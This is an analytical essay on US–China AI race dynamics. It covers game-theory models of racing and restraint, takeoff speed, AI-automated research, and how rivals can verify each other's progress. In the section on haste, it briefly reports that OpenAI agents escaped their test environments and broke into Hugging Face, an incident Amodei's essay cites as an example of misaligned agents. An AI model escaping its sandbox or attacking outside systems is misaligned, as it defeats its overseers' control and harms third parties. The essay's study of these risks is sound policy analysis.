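In the tables, the two countries are equals and have only two choices. Earlier research examined how far competitors might lower their safety standards, starting with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting the effort it put into safety. The more effort the winner put into safety, the better its chance of avoiding disaster.

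Suppose a team would have to give up 1 unit of capability to remove all risk of disaster. One team leads another by 0.2, both know it, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If both give up 0.5 for safety, the trailing team can win by giving up just under 0.3 instead. The leader then has to cut its safety too. The cuts stop only when both teams are down to 0.2, because the trailing team could then win only by abandoning safety. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the teams thought losing was only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the cuts would stop at 0.5.

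*Racing to the Precipice* finds that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can also raise it. In the example, the leader cuts safety because it knows exactly how close its rival is. This complicates the case for a halt, which requires states to be able to see each other's progress.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds the option of waiting. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a risky technology, and each decides when to use it and how powerful a version to use. The state that is behind may gamble on a version it doesn't fully understand because it expects to lose if it waits.

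In a simplified version, suppose a laggard that waits is sure to lose. If it uses what it has now, it has a 19 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of losing anyway. Acting now is the better choice if losing is more than about 37 percent as bad as a disaster.

The most dangerous competitor is deeply hostile and somewhat behind, but still able to win. A laggard with no realistic chance will give up, and one that catches up can often achieve the same result more safely. In the earlier case of a sudden takeoff with a clear leader, the laggard had more reason to attack than to race. Stafford and colleagues show that it might also rush out unsafe AI. In their model, greater enmity either raises the lowest achievable risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

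### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

In the RAND tables, mutual restraint is stable if the shared loss is large enough. But in another paper, the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out. An earlier draft of that paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), shows how large a loss states might then accept.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, and the follower gets none of the prize. A state prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5. But leading is better than neither state deploying only if AGI is worth more than (10 + 0.2 × 1,000)/0.8 = 262.5. Between these values, both states race although each expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region and notes that a worse catastrophe widens it. If a catastrophe would cost 2,000, the upper limit rises to 512.5 and the lower one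 stays at 12.5.

The incentive to race is stronger if each state considers its own AI safer. Suppose a state believes its AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If it values the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000, getting there first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. An accident that made catastrophe seem worse would strengthen this motive. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot" would stop the race unless it led governments to change the rewards.

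One way to change them is to share the prize, but the split would have to be almost equal. With the original numbers, the suicide region disappears only when the follower receives about 49 percent of the prize.

Tan assumes that one state's restraint makes nobody safer, but a joint halt would improve safety by giving both states more time to make AI safe. Tan's result explains why states might fail to stop on their own. It gives less reason to think that a joint halt would fail if each state could verify that the other was complying, though Tan is pessimistic about voluntary pauses because they leave the contest for the prize unchanged.

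*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that the risk depends on who wins. Reaching superintelligence first carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a state that races and none for a state that pauses to maximize safety. If the careful state still wins, it prevents a dangerous victory by its rival, so caution can be the better choice even when the rival is racing.

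The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing. It measures the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. If both states followed the same policy, the clear leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning.

| Situation | A state pauses if its rival pauses when the cost exceeds | A state pauses even if its rival races when the cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|
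| Level rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level rivals, twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Clear leader | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard behind a clear leader | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Evenly matched rivals race below 1.6, face a trust dilemma between 1.6 and 8.9, and above 8.9 each pause whatever the other does. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because a burst of faster development is less likely to decide the winner. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach makes a pause harder.

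A clear leader has room to pause, but the laggard may see that pause as an opportunity. If the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win, the leader pauses even though the laggard races. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the obstacle to restraint is a laggard with some chance of winning.

A state that pauses in this model may still reach superintelligence first, so a pause isn't quite a halt. Under a real halt, a state that broke the agreement might be certain to win. If evenly matched rivals valued the status quo half as much as a safe win, the harm from a catastrophe would have to exceed about 2.3, instead of 1.6, to keep them from cheating.

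Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see the danger as high. They point to statements by leading researchers, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. But much of this evidence is American or British and dates from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order they cite. Two of the paper's seven writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Another, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the two papers aren't fully independent support for restraint.

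### What changes when states can respond

Governments can switch between racing and restraint over time, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. One strategy they study is to hold back until the rival accelerates, and then accelerate permanently.

A rival's ability to respond to cheating can preserve restraint even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and ignore any profits made before then. A state that secretly accelerates gains an advantage worth 16 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so the advantage is worth 1.6 on average. Accelerating also brings on a shared loss of 10, so the state is better off not cheating. If the chance of AGI arriving in a round is 70 percent, the advantage is worth 11.2 on average, which exceeds the loss, so the state gains by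 cheating.

A round is the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond, so more rounds remain when AGI is distant and states can detect cheating quickly. Restraint is easiest to maintain under those conditions. It becomes harder as AGI gets closer, even if nobody's view of the danger has changed.

Profits earned before AGI could strengthen or weaken the case for restraint. If a race wastes money and causes accidents, steady development may earn both countries more while they wait for AGI. But if the first company to release a better model wins most of the customers, racing becomes profitable long before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues leave these returns unspecified and assume that both governments agree on the risks and rewards. A government that privately thought the catastrophe unlikely could be in a prisoner's dilemma while its rival thought they were in a trust dilemma.

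Root is less optimistic about repeated choices. In Root's basic model, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The competition gets worse if the game is repeated, if AGI might produce "wonder weapons", or if each side has the option of a pre-emptive strike.

The two RAND studies may differ because retaliation deters cheating only if the cheater still has something to fear from it. The prospect of a renewed race would not deter a state that expected a wonder weapon to protect it from retaliation. Root's result also suggests that rivals who can't trust each other may end up in the mutual sabotage that MAIM describes, even though both would be better off with an agreement that made it unnecessary.

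### Whether there is a race to stop

In September 2026, Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote the remark, doubt that China shares this view. They find little sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies that stand to benefit. The United States has not consistently acted on Trump's view either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

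Tan describes the United States and China as already in a full-blown arms race. Roussel and colleagues report that critics of a halt point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plans are not proof of what the Chinese government wants, but an American official could reasonably worry about them.

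In a trust dilemma, such worries can start a race that neither side wanted. With the shared loss at 25, each state will hold back only if it is at least 64 percent confident that the other will too. If talk of an inevitable race lowers that confidence from 70 to 60 percent, both speed up, which confirms each one's fears.

Supporters of restraint disagree about what an agreement should cover. Katzke and Futerman favour a treaty limited to superintelligence projects, because AI is too widely used for governments to control all of it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on capability would last, since better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint work on safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of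 nuclear weapons. No government gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety.

But shared safety research could sometimes backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, two states with fairly low enmity hold back from using their most powerful technology when each use carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk to just under 17 percent, both start using the technology as soon as they can, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger improvements reduce the danger, as do small ones if hostile states would have used the technology anyway.

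A halt that both sides trusted would also reduce the temptation to attack. In the earlier bargaining model, if the laggard's chance of winning a war stays at 0.4, the test gives 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.5 = 0.35, well below the threshold of 1. Katzke and Futerman hope that the prospect of war would be enough to keep states from breaking the agreement, but that prospect also makes a false suspicion of cheating dangerous.

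## Whether a faster transition would be safer

Supporters of a halt want more time before superintelligence. Some writers think a long approach to AGI is dangerous, because rivals would spend years guessing at each other's progress. Another argument for speed is that one state should get well ahead so that it has time to be careful later.

### A short passage through uncertainty

In Perry World House's collection on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about AI endangers peace more than AI's power does. Before AGI arrives, governments have to guess what their rivals' systems can do and what those rivals would fight over. They can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin,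 Korea and Cuba.

Suppose the uncertain period carries a 2 percent chance of a disastrous misjudgement each year. The total chance is about 33 percent over 20 years and about 10 percent over five. But haste may make each year more dangerous. If it raises the annual chance above about 7.8 percent, a five-year transition is riskier than a 20-year one at 2 percent.

Kreps also expects AGI to help keep the peace once it exists. For example, it could forecast the economic damage from sanctions or the chance that a blockade would lead to escalation. Governments and companies would build their own forecasting systems but agree on common ways to test them and report the results. Rivals who saw similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. This seems plausible for crises that start from a misunderstanding, but forecasts would help less when they are accurate and unwelcome, since a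 state may attack because it has learned that it is falling behind.

### What haste does to the risk

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same Perry World House collection, thinks speed makes each year much more dangerous. Companies that want to be first skimp on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held back a finished model for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this change. If they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release, and he sees little sign of that.

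Later events support the charge. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace might therefore slow a company only a little, or not at all.

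Brundage expects haste to cause several kinds of international crisis. In a "flash war", automated military systems would react to each other too fast for people to step in, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. A state might also launch a preventive attack to stop a rival from getting AI that could neutralize its nuclear forces. The other two crises are a terrorist attack planned with AI and a loss of control over an AI system.

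The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up contacts between their armed forces. Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. In the bargaining model, a faster transition is also more dangerous, because a sudden shift in power leaves no time for the concessions that could keep the peace.

Part of the apparent disagreement between Kreps and Brundage comes from their different timelines. Kreps estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A ten-year transition would therefore be quick on Kreps's timeline but extremely slow on Brundage's.

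They also assume different levels of visibility. Kreps's argument requires the main governments and companies to see each other's test results, training run sizes and similar signals. Kreps admits that a state could lose out by opening up while its rival stayed secret. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. At the moment, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Kreps's case for a fast and open transition is reasonable, but it does not apply to a fast and secret one.

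### Spending a lead on caution

Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader can give up part of its lead to work on safety does not depend on openness. If two states are about even, neither has a lead to give up.

The safety race model described earlier gives this some support. In that model, a lead of 0.2 left an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same assumptions, a lead of 0.6 would let the leader devote 0.6 to safety and cut the chance to 40 percent. However, the model assumes that the leader wants to use its whole lead for safety and that the laggard cannot attack.

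The head of a leading AI company now makes a version of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His reasons are that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace among democracies, then seeking a global agreement. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

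According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei's essay also says that democracies should slow down on their own only by the amount of the American lead over Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate them militarily. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

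### How large the American lead is

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts the gap at three to six months for Chinese models that anyone can download, and cites broader estimates of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. AEI reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute also said about seven months at a hearing. A commenter in the forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) makes a more recent comparison. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capability index. The first American model to exceed that score came out six months earlier, on April 23.

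These figures compare publicly available models. One security specialist told The Cipher Brief that China also runs unreleased models, so outsiders don't know how good those models are. American companies also keep some models private, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for safety work, which is more than a lead of seven months would provide. If American companies ran at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would last 14 months. The Americans would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain seven months for safety work, about 30 to 60 percent of what Amodei hopes for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland recommends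 pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying hard to negotiate one.

Parrack replies that the important American lead is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. The leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two were equally capable. It could match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Brookings agrees that American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital have left Chinese companies short of computing power.

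But if American research were that much faster, the gap between the models should be growing. Wildeford and Delaney estimated it at about six months in 2025, and it hasn't changed much since. Chinese companies may be keeping up through more efficient methods or copying, since it is usually easier to follow than to lead. Parrack acknowledges that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal American models or train its own on their outputs. He counts time to improve security as a benefit of slowing down.

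### How the lead looks from behind

A country's lead in AI may reassure it but frighten its rival. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. According to a 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites, Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

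Parrack argues that with nine times China's computing power, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. The argument is meant to reassure Americans that they can safely slow down, but a Chinese planner could read the same figures as a forecast of American domination.

Using the whole lead for caution would reduce that fear, because the rivals would end up level. But near-equal rivals have the strongest reason to race if they are approaching a sudden jump. In the half-speed example, the United States would lose its margin after 14 months, possibly when a little extra speed mattered most. It could avoid this by keeping part of the lead, which would leave less time for safety, or by persuading China to slow down as well.

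Some of the alarm about short leads may be premature. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months gives little military advantage, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. Bauschard adds that a country might have the best model and still lag in robotics, manufacturing or trained engineers. But a short lead matters much more if AI research speeds up.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

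Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from less than 1 percent in February (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories, and Claude rated how far AI had automated each one. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone.

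This measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, roughly connects the two, because the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits the speed of the whole. The table shows how fast research would go if AI eliminated part of the time it takes and left the rest unchanged.

| Share of research time that AI eliminates | Speed of research compared with before |
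|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Anthropic's 26 percent is a share of tasks, not hours, and AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the first row is only a rough guide. The more important pattern is that if automation spread at a steady rate, research would accelerate slowly for a long time and then very quickly. The step from 90 to 95 percent adds more speed than all the earlier steps combined.

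Google DeepMind's experience is consistent with the early part of that pattern. The company reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites company figures showing that in September AI made 91.3 percent of code changes, but only 11.9 percent of requests to merge new code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

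A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true. If each advance takes more effort than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

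Amodei's claim that progress has become drastically faster is harder to reconcile with DeepMind's report. The two companies may have had different experiences or be using different measures. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the same progress can look steady on one scale and exponential on another. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

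### Whether progress could explode

Ord examines what happens if AI keeps improving the AI that does the research. Many models assume that capability A grows at a rate of kAʳ, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, but the models suggest that progress could become almost unlimited within a short time.

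These models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can begin work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose each generation adds the square of its capability, A, so that A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If every generation takes a year, A grows extremely fast but is still finite at any date. It can become infinite by a definite date only if the gains add up without limit and generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

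Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings then take three years and nine months, and after that speed grows 16-fold each year, which is far faster than the original 1.4-fold a year but is still ordinary exponential growth.

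Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving a model's main training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Governments could also impose a minimum. Huxiu reports that Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a breakthrough model in research on the next one. This would limit a company to about four to six generations a year but would not bind a rival in a country without the rule.

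The type of improvement also affects who pulls ahead. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguished three types of intelligence explosion in 2025. In the first, AI improves only software and runs on existing chips. In the second, it also designs better chips. In the third, it also automates the production of chips, which would involve factories and suppliers in many countries. Each round of improvement is quickest in the software type, which could happen inside one company, so it is the most likely to produce a sudden gap that rivals notice late. An explosion that needed new factories would take years and give rivals more warning.

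Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without an intelligence explosion. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of progress every year. A rival six months behind would then lag by as much as five years of progress at the old pace, even if the rival had sped up just as much. Safety research and political decisions might not speed up along with AI research.

### The takeoff that the evidence favours

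The evidence fairly strongly favours a gradual start. AI has taken over more and more of the research without yet producing a clear jump at every leading company, and the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed around half a year. This is currently closest to the slow and level takeoff, although the American advantage in computing power could widen the gap. Mazarr's account of many uneven steps fits this stage well.

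There is weaker evidence that progress will later accelerate over months to years. The rapid growth in AI-led research at Anthropic suggests that it could, and Amdahl's law suggests that most of the acceleration would come late. But training runs and chip production still take months or years, and Ord notes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. If progress did accelerate, a steady six-month gap could become a large difference in capability, with a clear leader. A takeoff lasting only weeks has the least support, because it would need generation times far shorter than those of the improvements that matter most.

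A takeoff lasting months to years weakens the argument that speed is safer, because it falls in the range where IAPS considers a preventive attack most likely. A government could complete the transition before anyone reacted only if takeoff took weeks, which generation times make unlikely. Going faster would probably still give the rival time to attack but leave less time to negotiate.

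## What rivals can see of each other's AI progress

A takeoff lasting months to years gives a lagging state time to attack, but the state must first notice that it is falling behind. Being able to see a rival's progress can make conflict less likely or more likely. If a government can see that its rival isn't making a breakthrough, it has no need to build more data centres, or bomb the rival's, out of fear of one. But if the breakthrough is real, the government learns when to act and which buildings to hit. Karl Mueller argues similarly in Perry World House's collection that openness about AI may calm a rival's suspicions but also tends to make the rival better able to attack.

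### Fewer alarms, but more convincing ones

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is near a dangerous breakthrough. A government's warning system catches 80 percent of real cases and gives false alarms in 20 percent of the others. In 100 such situations it sounds 26 times, 8 correctly and 18 falsely, so an alarm is right about 31 percent of the time. A better system, which catches 95 percent of real cases and gives false alarms in 5 percent of the others, sounds 14 times and is right about 68 percent of the time.

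Better visibility nearly halves the number of alarms, but each alarm gives a government much stronger grounds to act. The number of attacks could rise or fall, depending on how sure the government wants to be before it attacks. The table shows how often it would attack at different thresholds of certainty. The 24 percent threshold comes from the earlier bargaining example, in which the laggard feared a sudden loss of power.

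| Attacks if it puts the chance of a breakthrough above | No warning system | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always | 26% of cases | 14% of cases |
| 24% | Never | 26% of cases | 14% of cases |
| 50% | Never | Never | 14% of cases |
| 70% | Never | Never | Never |

A very frightened government, which would attack at a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, becomes less dangerous with any warning system. Even when the weaker system gives no warning, the chance of a breakthrough falls to about 3 percent, which is below that threshold. A government with a threshold of 24 percent is most dangerous with the weaker system, and would attack less with no system at all. One that wants to be at least half sure attacks only if it has the better system.

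Kreps, who regards ambiguity as the main danger, seems to have the frightened government in mind. The engineer Eric Drexler worries more about the cautious one. His *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that lasting uncertainty gives states a reason to cooperate, and that becoming confident about who will win could provoke an extreme response from the loser. Drexler also doubts that governments know how much their rivals can see. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it came to light in 2023.

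### Why secrecy can invite an attack

The example treats the 10 percent as fixed, but a state that expects its rival to notice a dangerous project may never start one. Debs and Monteiro (2014) build a theory of preventive war on this point in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, not from economic growth. If rivals can see those investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters governments from making them, and peace prevails. If rivals can't, a state may be tempted to invest in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

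Suppose a secret project costs a state 5 and brings a gain of 50 if no rival notices in time, but a rival that notices will attack and inflict a loss of 100. The project is worth starting only if the chance of discovery is below 30 percent. Below that level, the rival has good reason to assume that the project exists, and finding no evidence of it should do little to reassure the rival. Such suspicions can be wrong, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

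Deterrence also makes an alarm more likely to be false. If better visibility discourages enough secret projects to cut the chance of a breakthrough from 10 to 2 percent, the better warning system sounds in about 7 percent of cases, and only 28 percent of those alarms are correct. A government in that position should look for more evidence before it does anything drastic.

Debs and Monteiro's model gives more hope for transparency than the earlier bargaining model, in which the laggard attacked even though it could see the shift in power coming, because their rising state can choose not to rise. Visibility may therefore deter a government from starting a dedicated superintelligence project, which it has the power to cancel. But if the shift comes from commercial growth, the government can't easily cancel a whole AI industry with paying customers, and the laggard may only learn how much time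 it has left. The theory also assumes that a preventive attack would work, which critics of MAIM doubt.

### What outsiders can observe

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Chinese AI campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. Epoch concluded that the first building was running in June 2025 partly because moving fans on its cooling towers had left coloured smears in the satellite image. Later clues included water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 three buildings were running. Epoch estimated that they had 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison. Epoch could also tell that one part of the campus lacked the cooling that AI chips need.

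A rival could learn a lot about the balance of computing power from such work. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Huawei campus has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's tracker covers 86 sites, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Epoch finds sites largely through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Its coverage is therefore probably worst for sites that somebody wants to hide, though intelligence agencies have other ways to find them.

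Electricity use is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. To hide them, a state could spread the chips over 13 sites of 10 megawatts each. An electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt load, but according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it would look much like that of a paper mill, a chemical plant or a large hospital. Splitting one training run across 13 sites would be harder than running it at one, so hiding the chips this way would probably slow the project.

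The best way to hide a data centre may be to disguise it as an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large training run needs so much hands-on maintenance that doing it underwater would be extremely difficult. A data centre in a mine or an artificial cavern would be easier to maintain, and one in a disguised building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff coming and going would not look suspicious.

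Analysts can also count chips. Epoch's January 2026 database, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Knowing how many chips a country has doesn't reveal what it does with them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its computing power, Washington would need something like the identity checks banks run on their customers.

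Released models are the easiest evidence to study, since anyone can test them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models available for download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Like the earlier estimates of the American lead, this figure leaves out unreleased models.

### What stays inside the laboratory

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the model's *System Card* (2026) six weeks later, on 7 April. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If AI made research ten times as fast, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress at the old pace, and a rival might hear about that progress only afterwards.

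Some models may never be released. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report that it had an internal model better than its best public one. In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. By then, an unreleased version of Claude had helped an Anthropic mathematician find a way to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A foreign government could learn from this result that a remarkable model existed, but not what else the model could do.

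One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and use it to produce the cheaper models they sell. This would save money and make the large model harder for competitors to copy. Public models would then give rivals only a lower bound on a company's capabilities. Other interviewees expected leaks, boasting and the need for revenue to reveal companies' progress.

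Internal use also gives regulators less information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that it doesn't produce the outside signals that selling a model does, such as customers, reviews and complaints. The company itself may not know everything its model can do, because according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) it is unclear whether companies test internal models as they test public ones. If a company hasn't run those tests, even a well-placed spy would have no results to report.

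Algorithms and automated research are even harder to observe. A data centre looks much the same from space whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can gain new abilities without a new training run.

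Rivals can therefore watch each other's build-up fairly well but may miss the moment when it becomes dangerous. This should help arms race stability more than crisis stability. Satellite pictures can show a government that its rival has not secretly doubled its computing power, so the government can avoid a needless response. But they reveal little about whether AI has begun to design its own successors, which is the event that supporters of MAIM most want states to detect.

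Company disclosures could fill part of this gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies report the capabilities and uses of their internal models, along with their safeguards and oversight. But confidential reports to American regulators would not reassure the Chinese government. If the reports were public, and Chinese companies did not publish their own, the Chinese government would learn more than the American government did.

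### The dead zone for arms control

Governments could agree to show each other what satellites miss. In Perry World House's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this would be unusually hard for AI. Military and civilian AI look alike, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to know what it was for. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so close inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

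Nuclear energy avoided the dead zone because it has a narrow range of uses. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces. Inspecting an AI model would probably reveal its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify. For example, a crewless cargo ship carrying hidden missile launchers could look like any other crewless cargo ship.

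Governments can make technologies easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets stayed above ground, so the two were easy to distinguish.

Vaynman and Volpe want to create such differences through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would agree to mark military AI with digital watermarks, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions easier for auditors to follow. They would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies outside the treaty faced losses of $600 million a year.

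The cartel could make an arms race in drones or missiles less secretive, but it looks much less effective in a race to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe say it would work only if a secret lead could neither last long nor bring a large advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. They also assume that commercial pressure will keep breakthroughs fairly visible, which the unreleased models of 2026 make less certain. Rules for marking weapons also would not cover a company automating its own research, the work that rivals fear most, because the company is not building a weapon.

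Cryptography may let states inspect each other's AI while exposing fewer secrets. Lawfare describes methods by which one state could run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result was genuine, without revealing the data. This could answer much of the objection that inspections would expose secrets at declared sites, but it would not reveal undeclared data centres.

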